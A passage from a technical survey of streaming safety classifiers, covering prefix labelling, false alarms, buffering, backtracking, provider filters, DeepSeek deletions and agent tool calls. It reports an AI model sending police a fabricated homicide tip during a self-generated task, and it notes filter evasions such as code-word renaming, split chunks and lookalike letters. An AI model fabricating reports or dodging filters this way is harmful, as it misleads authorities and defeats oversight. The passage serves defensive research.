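Recent work has focused more on recovery without deletion. *SafeRI* (2026) trains models that handle images and text to break off with a sentence such as "I should stop here" and continue safely, but anything already written remains. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A separate classifier finds where the reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model practises continuing from there to a safe answer. They argue that fixed training examples cover too few of the mistakes a model makes, which fits the difference between BSAFE+ and RLBF. On one collection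 of attack prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 91.3% of the time after Self-ReSET training, compared with 74.9% after training on fixed unsafe beginnings.

They also tried reasoning in which the harmful purpose enters gradually and each step looks acceptable. The same model answered safely in 23.5% of cases, and an 8-billion-parameter model in 37%. Without the training, neither model gave any safe answers.

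## Tests of classifiers that watch unfinished answers for harm

A single deceptive prompt can make a self-correcting model write harmful text and fail to retract it. Developers can instead run a separate classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Judging an unfinished answer is harder than judging a complete one, partly because the right verdict isn't obvious.

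### Where an answer becomes harmful

Suppose an assistant tells a stranger, "The Lees are away until Friday. They keep a spare key under the blue flowerpot. Their alarm has been broken since March." Most people would call the complete answer harmful, but each sentence is ordinary by itself. Readers will disagree about whether the answer became harmful at "flowerpot", at "broken" or earlier.

Most training datasets label only complete answers, as Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out. Copying that label onto every token doesn't work because, as *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) notes, it would mark words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful answer.

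People can't reliably supply the missing labels either. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say they asked annotators for the first unsafe sentence because agreement on single tokens was low. They then dropped the answers on which annotators still disagreed, which left 813 ordinary answers and 569 that include the model's reasoning. This step would likely remove an answer like the one about the Lees, so the test probably favours harm that appears in one identifiable place.

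### Detecting a boundary and forecasting an ending

A boundary detector checks whether the text so far is harmful, while a forecaster estimates how harmful the complete answer is likely to be.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a boundary detector that scores every token. To label its training data, Zhao and colleagues had several language models complete each prefix of a harmful answer. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen, judged the completed texts. If at least 85% were unsafe or "controversial" (a label for borderline cases), a large language model judged the prefix alone, without guessing what would follow. Zhao and colleagues set the boundary at the last token of the shortest prefix that failed both tests, and labeled that token and all later ones harmful.

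The second test keeps the boundary from being placed too early. In the clinic example, 99% of answers that begin with "Sure" go on to give Ms Lee's number, so the first test alone would put the boundary at "Sure". A judge that sees only "Sure" finds nothing private in it, so the boundary moves to the digits.

StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' forecaster, has no such second test. They sampled 16 continuations of each prefix, four from each of four models, scored the results with a Qwen3Guard classifier, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. "Sure" would therefore get a score near 0.99. StreamGuard is a value function that predicts harm instead of reward, so its scores depend on which model writes the rest. It flagged 85.9% of harmful test answers in time when all its training continuations came from one Qwen2.5 model, and 93.8% when they all came from one Llama 3 model.

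A boundary detector may flag a false claim that the next sentence refutes, and a forecaster may flag text that contains nothing wrong yet. So neither method tests for bad prefixes in the formal sense, which are prefixes that no continuation can repair.

SentGuard, a classifier from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), judges the text at the end of each sentence. They trained it on StreamSafe, their collection of 62,000 full and partial conversations labelled for the harm visible so far. For harmful answers, they sampled partial texts more heavily around the first unsafe sentence. On the public WildGuardTest collection, SentGuard caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on complete answers.

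Completing and judging every prefix many times takes a lot of computation, but may not be necessary. StreamGuard did about as well when Kavumba and colleagues labelled only roughly every eighth token. SingProbe, a small classifier that uses the chatbot's internal state, needs labels only for complete answers. Its training gives more weight to tokens that already look risky, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer has little effect on the training.

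### What F1 measures

Papers on these classifiers mostly report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Papers usually give the result as a percentage. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and a classifier flags 80 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 89%, recall 80% and F1 84%. With 10,000 harmless answers instead of 100, the same false alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms, and precision would drop to 7% and F1 to 14%. Harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use than in safety benchmarks, so a high F1 on a benchmark doesn't mean that most alarms will be correct in ordinary use.

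An answer counts as flagged if a streaming classifier raises an alarm at any point in it, so streaming F1 doesn't measure how early the alarm comes.

### Unfinished and complete answers compared

On seven English collections, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged an F1 of 81.1, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, which judges the complete answer, averaged 83.9. Kavumba and colleagues used six of these collections and counted the "controversial" label as unsafe, and the two models then scored 80.4 and 83.6. StreamGuard scored 81.9. By this measure, classifiers that judge the text as it appears score about two or three points lower than one that judges the complete answer.

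StreamGuard's lead of 1.5 points over Qwen3Guard-Stream may not be due to forecasting alone. The two have different base models, and StreamGuard was trained partly on the training portions of three of the six collections, although its largest gain was on one of the other three.

SentGuard also does well on complete answers, with an average F1 of 88.7 on five collections, compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. Without StreamSafe, one of the five, the averages are 86.2 for SentGuard and 86.8 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, so detecting harm early doesn't seem to make SentGuard much less accurate on complete answers.

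### How early the alarms come

Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell within the first unsafe sentence in nearly 86% of the 813 ordinary answers. The classifier had more difficulty with answers that included reasoning, detecting the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 answers and counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence. They measured false alarms on harmless answers that share many words with harmful requests:

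| 8-billion-parameter version | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The unsafe sentence is the first one in 91% of these answers, according to a footnote, so the test provides little evidence about detecting harm that develops late. It also can't penalise an alarm for coming too early, because every answer is harmful. A classifier that always raised an alarm at the first token would be on time in every case.

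Yu and colleagues counted how many harmful answers each classifier flagged within two sentences, and how many harmless answers it flagged at any point:

| Collection | Caught in two sentences, Qwen3Guard-Stream | Caught in two sentences, SentGuard | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard-Stream | Harmless flagged, SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 83.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% | 98.3% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
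| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 88.7% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 36.9% | 89.8% | 12.6% | about 4.8% |

On average, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. The last figure in the table follows from that average. The gap on StreamSafe exists partly because SentGuard was trained on the same collection. The WildGuardTest result is better evidence, because SentGuard caught far more harmful answers there with almost the same false alarm rate. But this measure also counts an alarm in the second sentence as a full success when the harm begins in the sixth.

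### How false alarms accumulate

A classifier that works well on complete answers can raise many false alarms when it is run repeatedly on an unfinished answer. Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 95.3 on complete StreamSafe answers, which means it raised at most about one false alarm for every ten harmful answers it caught. When Yu and colleagues ran it on every partial answer, it flagged 45.4% of the harmless answers at some point. WildGuard, another classifier for complete answers, had an F1 of 95.4 on the complete answers and flagged 45.2% of the harmless ones when run on every partial answer.

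More checks mean more chances for an error. If each check of a harmless answer has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the probability of at least one alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate per check, f, is 0.1%, 50 sentence checks produce at least one alarm in about 5% of harmless answers, and 1,000 token checks do so in about 63%. To keep the rate for token checks below 5% of harmless answers, f would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

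Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after it has flagged two tokens in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the 63% false-alarm rate for a whole answer to about 0.1%. But neighbouring prefixes follow the same prompt and differ by a single token, so a classifier that wrongly flags one token will probably wrongly flag the next. If all 1,000 verdicts always agreed, the false-alarm rate for the whole answer would be the same as for a single check, and the rule would make no difference.

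*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) contains evidence that a classifier's errors on different tokens are correlated. In an intermediate version of that classifier, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. If errors were independent, with a 0.1% chance at each token, only about 0.5% of the first alarms in 1,000-token answers would come that early. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for harmless answers that the classifier eventually flagged and 0.24 for those it didn't. One token contains almost no information about an answer, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

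Correlation makes long answers less likely to trigger a false alarm than the formula predicts, but it concentrates the errors on certain requests. A nurse who asks about maximum doses may get a false alarm every time, while most users never see one. Correlation also prevents developers from calculating the false-alarm rate for whole answers from the rate per token, so they have to measure it directly.

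Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of 1,703 harmless answers at any point. It caught 84.7% of 813 harmful answers, a median of 7 tokens after the harm began. When they lowered the limit to 1%, it caught 61.0%, a median of 17 tokens after the harm began. SingProbe, which adds much less computation, caught 71.8% at the 5% limit and 48.5% at the 1% limit.

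### When the evidence comes later

Even a perfect classifier would make some errors, because unfinished text may not yet contain the evidence needed to judge it. For example, an alarm after the first sentence of the earlier answer about antibiotics would be false, because the answer refutes its false claim in the second sentence. An alarm would also be false after a short story's opening line, "I buried him behind the shed on Sunday, before anyone was awake", if the story introduces the detective a paragraph later.

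The answer about the Lees poses the opposite problem. Many harmless messages say that a family is away until Friday, so a classifier that flagged the first sentence would raise many false alarms. If it waited for the third sentence, the stranger might already know where the key is.

Forecasting helps when the ending is predictable. If 95% of answers that open with the claim about antibiotics go on to reject it, the correct forecast of harm is 0.05 and the answer can continue. But if half of the likely continuations are harmful, even a perfect forecast is 0.5, and either stopping or continuing would be a mistake half the time.

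Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built *FreoStream* on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. They note that a token classifier may block the phrase "how to overdose" even in a text about preventing overdoses. Only when FreoStream's first stage flags a token does a second stage write a summary of what will probably come next, reason about the whole and give its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both stages classify it as unsafe. *PGuard* (2026), a system for models that handle images and text, also sends flagged content to a separate reasoning guard.

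To train the second stage, Wang and colleagues collected prefixes that the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged, some from harmful answers and some from harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote the predictions and the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the predictions against what had really followed. They then tested the system on answers from GPT-4o to jailbreak prompts and to harmless requests that sound dangerous:

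| System | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| FreoStream without the second stage | 28.7% | 12.0% |

The last row shows that reasoning about the continuation accounts for the drop in refusals, while additional training of the first stage accounts for the better defence against attacks. The second stage let slightly more attacks through, which happens whenever it wrongly cancels an alarm, and it can't catch anything the first stage missed. The harmless requests were chosen to be difficult, so refusal rates in ordinary use should be lower. Wang and colleagues measured refusals and successful attacks but not how many tokens passed before an alarm. The chatbot keeps writing while the second stage runs, so the second verdict arrives later than the first alarm.

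### Stopping compared with backing up

If a system stops generating at every alarm, a false alarm at token 100 of a 400-token answer means the user loses the remaining 300 tokens. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures this loss for video as the share of harmless frames that never reach the viewer. If the system backs up and tries again instead, only the passage it rewrites is lost, as long as a later attempt passes.

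Zhao and colleagues tested *CARE* (2025), a method that rolls the text back when a classifier raises an alarm and has the model write a critique of its answer before trying again. They used a 40-token buffer and allowed up to five retries, with Qwen3-4B as the chatbot and a Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size as the classifier. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of answers rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% when a large Qwen model judged them, and from 64.7% to 95.7% when WildGuard did. Users had to wait for an average of 70 extra tokens. When the chatbot reasoned before answering, the share rated safe by the large Qwen model rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the wait was 101 tokens.

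This is direct evidence that retraction can work against harmful text when it uses an outside classifier. The experiment didn't include a version that stopped at the first alarm, though, so it doesn't show whether retrying was less safe than stopping, or by how much. Retrying gives the classifier more chances to miss something harmful, as the earlier calculation showed.

A system that backtracks can also use a more sensitive threshold, because a false alarm makes it rewrite some text rather than end the answer. For the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, accepting false alarms on 5% of harmless answers instead of 1% raised detection from 61.0% to 84.7%. At the 5% rate, a system that stops at every alarm would interrupt one harmless answer in twenty. If the system instead rewrites 40 tokens up to five times, each false alarm adds 40 to 200 tokens, which averages 2 to 10 tokens per harmless answer,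 plus any reflection.

This calculation assumes that a retry eventually passes. If each new passage had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, five failures in a row would be extremely rare. But if the prompt itself triggers the alarm, all five retries will probably fail, and the system must then stop anyway or release text it has flagged. Backing up therefore helps less when errors are correlated. A retry can also pass because the model has removed useful information. If it drops the maximum dose from the nurse's answer, the answer may still read fluently and the nurse may not notice the omission.

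The kind of classifier also affects how far the system should back up. A boundary detector flags harm when it becomes visible, and a 40-token buffer may not reach back to the decision that led to it. A forecaster's score should rise at that decision, for example at the word "Sure", so a program could return to the last prefix with a low score. Kavumba and colleagues evaluated StreamGuard for blocking answers, but not for choosing where a new attempt should begin.

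## What deployed systems do before and after text is released

A system that backtracks can retract text unnoticed only before the user sees it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CARE held back 40 tokens so that it could rewrite them before they were shown. A streaming service can also hold back the whole answer until a final check, or show every token immediately and remove text later if a check fails.

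### How much delay a buffer adds

If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service always holds back the latest 100, users see the first word two seconds later. A 400-token answer takes eight seconds to write, so holding back the whole answer delays the first word by eight seconds. The last word arrives at about the same time either way, because the service can release everything it holds once the model has finished and the text has passed the last check.

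Users see no sign of a retraction if the buffer still holds everything the program has to remove. Suppose the harm begins at token 150 and the classifier raises an alarm at token 157. The harmful part is eight tokens long, so a 100-token buffer still holds all of it. But if the program has to go back to a "Sure" at the beginning, it must remove all 157 tokens, and the user has already seen the first 57. Likewise, when a model trained with RLBF outputs a command to delete X tokens, the deletion is invisible only if the service still holds all X.

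Releasing text in blocks protects users less than always holding back the same number of tokens, because the buffer is empty after each release. With blocks of 100 tokens, if harmful text begins at token 195 and triggers an alarm at token 205, the service has already released six harmful tokens (195 to 200). A buffer that always holds the latest 100 tokens would have withheld all six.

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways to divide a stream for checking. A program can send each batch of N characters to the filter once, or send the latest N characters every time X new ones arrive, which gives the filter some context. After an alarm, the program stops the model and either revokes the harmful text already shown or replaces it with a prepared response. So even a program that checks each segment before showing it may need to remove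 earlier segments that looked harmless on their own.

Rewriting also interrupts the display. At 50 tokens a second, a program that deletes 40 of the 100 tokens it holds needs 0.8 seconds to refill the buffer. The average of 70 extra tokens in the CARE test would take 1.4 seconds. A service could avoid most of these pauses by releasing text more slowly than the model writes it. If it released ten tokens a second, it would be holding 400 tokens after ten seconds. Text would still appear faster than most people read, which is about four words or roughly five tokens a second, but anyone skimming the answer or copying code from it would have to wait.

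### A guard that checks each chunk before releasing it

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes the guard that checks streamed text in Bee, an AI product made by the Singapore company HEOSSI. The guard enforces a list of rules, each made up of two text patterns. An answer breaks a rule when both patterns have appeared somewhere in it. The real patterns are secret, so Frost explains the method with a harmless rule whose patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape":

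| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found | "shape" found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, provisionally | No | Release |
| "s" and a space | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color" and a space | colors color | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes, permanently | Yes, provisionally | Withhold |

The first chunk matches "color" only because the text ends there. The next letter turns the word into "colors", which no longer matches. A guard that had recorded the match permanently would wrongly block an answer that mentioned "colors" and later a "shape". In the third chunk, the space shows that the word is complete, so the guard can record the match permanently. The fourth chunk completes the match for the whole rule, so the guard withholds that chunk and ends the answer.

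The match on "shape" is also provisional, because the next letter could have been an "s". The prefix was still viable, so the guard raised a false alarm. An edit automaton could hold the chunk until the next character arrived, but Frost's guard has to decide on each chunk immediately.

For each pattern in such rules, Frost's guard runs a small state machine that reads every character once and records its progress. The simplest alternative, scanning the whole answer again after every chunk, takes longer as the answer grows. Scanning only the last few hundred characters isn't reliable, because a pattern may allow any amount of text between its beginning and its end. At the end of each chunk, the guard copies the machine's state and evaluates the copy as if the text stopped there. This gives the provisional result without affecting how the machine reads the next chunk.

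Frost proves that with this shortcut, the guard makes the same decision at each chunk as a program that rescans everything, up to and including the first chunk they block. This holds for every list of rules in the permitted pattern language, every text and every way of dividing it into chunks. After each character, the machine is in the same state that a fresh scan would reach, so both programs find the same patterns at the end of each chunk and withhold the same chunk.

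The guard can pass or block the same answer depending on where the chunks end. If "color" has already appeared and "shapes" arrives as one chunk, the guard releases it. If "shape" and "s" arrive separately, it blocks "shape". The full rescan makes the same two decisions, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't support Frost's further claim that the way the text is divided becomes irrelevant to the decision.

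To test the programs themselves, Frost ran 101,653 cases with the real rules and 100,345 with a public set. The Python version, the TypeScript version and the full rescan agreed every time. Frost then measured how long the Python version took to check a harmless text of 16,384 characters:

| Characters per chunk | Frost's guard | Full rescan after each chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
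| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

Rescanning is faster with large chunks because Python's built-in pattern search is highly optimised and runs only 32 times. With 64-character chunks, the guard needs about 0.12 milliseconds per chunk, which no user would notice. These figures come from one machine, and Frost, HEOSSI's founder and chief technology officer, reports no independent replication.

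Frost stresses that the result concerns "policy conformance" and is not evidence that the text is safe. The guard can miss paraphrases, disguised spellings and lookalike letters from other alphabets. It also withholds only the chunk that completes a violation. Suppose the clinic's rule forbids text containing both the name "Lee" and the number "555-0142", and the model writes "Ms Lee is at 555-01" in one chunk and "42" in the next. The guard withholds the "42", but the user has already seen the rest and has only 100 numbers to try.

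### How large providers filter streamed answers

The large AI companies sell developers access to their models. The developers' own programs, called clients, receive the text and show it to users, so much of the responsibility for retracting text falls on the developers.

By default, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Developers can instead choose asynchronous filtering, in which the service sends every token immediately and checks the text in parallel. Microsoft then guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of a violation, which is about five seconds of text at four characters a token and 50 tokens a second.

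When the warning arrives, the service stops the stream, but the client has to remove whatever it has already shown. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous filter only to developers whose clients can do this. In its example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the words as the model writes them, then reports protected material somewhere in a range of 991 characters. The warning doesn't identify which words in that range triggered it, so the client has to remove the whole range to be sure of removing them.

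The messages also include a number called check_offset, which marks how far the filter has fully checked the text. A client could discard everything after that point and ask for a new continuation. This resembles a solver returning to the last prefix it has verified, except that the classifier that approved the text may have missed something.

Clients also have to detect when the filter hasn't run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the filter results.

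Anthropic uses classifiers that can stop a response partway through streaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks tokens in batches as the model produces them and judges them together with the user's prompt. The prompt matters because attackers had told models to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answers look harmless on their own. A small classifier screens every exchange using the model's internal state and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

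In a trial where it didn't affect the answers, this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation. Flags are rare enough, at one in 2,000 exchanges, that a service can end the answer at every alarm. The classifiers in the previous chapter's tests raised false alarms far more often, but they covered many kinds of harm and were often tested on deliberately difficult requests, while this system detects only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

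When a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with the label "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals will then continue until the client removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one, or clears the conversation. Retrying with the same model usually leads to another refusal, which suggests that the prompt often determines whether the classifier intervenes.

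Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells clients to discard any partial answer, but also describes a way to retry with a different Claude model. What happens to the partial answer depends on whether the client has already received it:

- If the client asked for the complete answer at once, the service drops the partial text, and the second model starts from the prompt.
- If the client is streaming, the second model continues from the partial text, and the client keeps what it has.

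The first case is a retraction before release, which removes the opening that led to the alarm, but the whole answer must be written again. In the second case, the new model starts from that opening, which may lead it in the same direction. Anthropic chooses the new model based on the type of refusal, and it may be a less capable one, whose help would be less dangerous.

Developers using OpenAI's tools mostly have to choose between waiting for the whole answer and risking that users see harmful text. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, its Guardrails library by default finishes every check before showing any output. If a developer turns on streaming, the checks run alongside the output and harmful text "may briefly appear". OpenAI also offers separate moderation scores, which it advises developers to review before they show the text or act on it. It warns against blocking text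 automatically based on these scores, because a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can be flagged.

### Answers that disappear from the screen

When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, reporters found that it deleted some answers after displaying them. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked its R1 model about Tiananmen Square, the website and app began to display a description of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and showed an apology saying the subject was "beyond my current scope". When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan, DeepSeek displayed an answer about its legal status, then replaced it a few seconds later with "Let's talk about something else."

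DW was still able to quote the answer in its article. Deleting a passage after it is displayed hides it only from people who have not finished reading it.

These reports show that DeepSeek displayed text and then removed it, but not what triggered the removal. The most likely explanation is a separate filter, since an ordinary language model can't delete text from a screen. A reporter can't tell from the outside whether such a filter is a trained classifier or a list of forbidden words.

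One deletion also doesn't prove that a service always blocks the subject. In Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, the testers saw an answer vanish as soon as it was complete, but the same prompt in a new chat produced a full answer that stayed. The second answer's wording may have differed enough to pass the filter, or the filter may have failed that time. DeepSeek refused some other questions immediately, including one about the massacre.

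Such cases can't show how common retraction is, either, because reporters notice deletions on the screen but see at most a pause when a service retracts text inside its buffer. The cases also involve political censorship rather than harmful instructions. The timing problem is the same for both, but the reports don't provide evidence of how accurately filters detect harm.

### Actions that deleting tokens can't undo

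An agent is a language model that can act through other programs, for example by sending emails or filling in web forms. It acts by writing a tool call, which is text that another program carries out. The action is released when that program runs the call, and deleting the call's tokens afterwards changes only the model's record of what it did.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site did not describe the perpetrator.

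Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. This was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

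A harm classifier that read only the tip would probably have passed it, because real witnesses write like that. To recognise the problem, a checker would have needed to know that the writer was a program that had seen nobody. A ban on submitting forms is a safety property and would have been much easier to enforce, because a program can detect a violation just before the form goes out. After the incident, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

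Tool calls are in one way easier to hold back than text. A call usually has to be complete before another program can run it, so a checker can judge the whole call, and no user is waiting to read it word by word. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive too late for streamed text, but they cover the contents of tool calls, and a client can wait for the scores before running a call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

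The task itself is still unfinished at that point. Reading a patient's file may be part of answering the patient's question or the first step in leaking the file, and the call looks the same in both cases. How long a program can wait before it has to decide depends on the action:

| Action | Can the program hold it for a check? | Can it be reversed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a file | Yes, by working on a copy | Yes, if the old version still exists and nobody has used the new one |
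| Send an email | Yes | No, the sender can only send a correction |
| Submit a form | Yes | Only if the recipient agrees to withdraw it |
| Buy a ticket | Yes, but the price may rise or the tickets may sell out | Sometimes, through a refund |
| Search a website | Only until the agent needs the result | No, the site has received the query |

The "undo" button that some email programs show after sending works by delaying the message for a few seconds, so it is a buffer too. The delay can be longer when nothing depends on the reply. For example, an agent could prepare twenty emails for a person to approve together at the end of the day. This doesn't work if the agent needs the reply to the first email before it can write the second, as in the example from Ligatti and colleagues.

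A program that backs up has to keep any action already taken in the model's record. Otherwise, the model might send the same email twice, or fail to correct a mistake because the prefix no longer contains it. Anthropic's rules for switching models partway through an answer do this for tools that run on its own servers, where the client keeps a call that has a result and drops one that doesn't. For tools that run on the client's side, the client drops the first model's calls. If it ran such a call as soon as the call arrived, instead of waiting for the stream to end, it would have carried out an action that the conversation no longer mentions.
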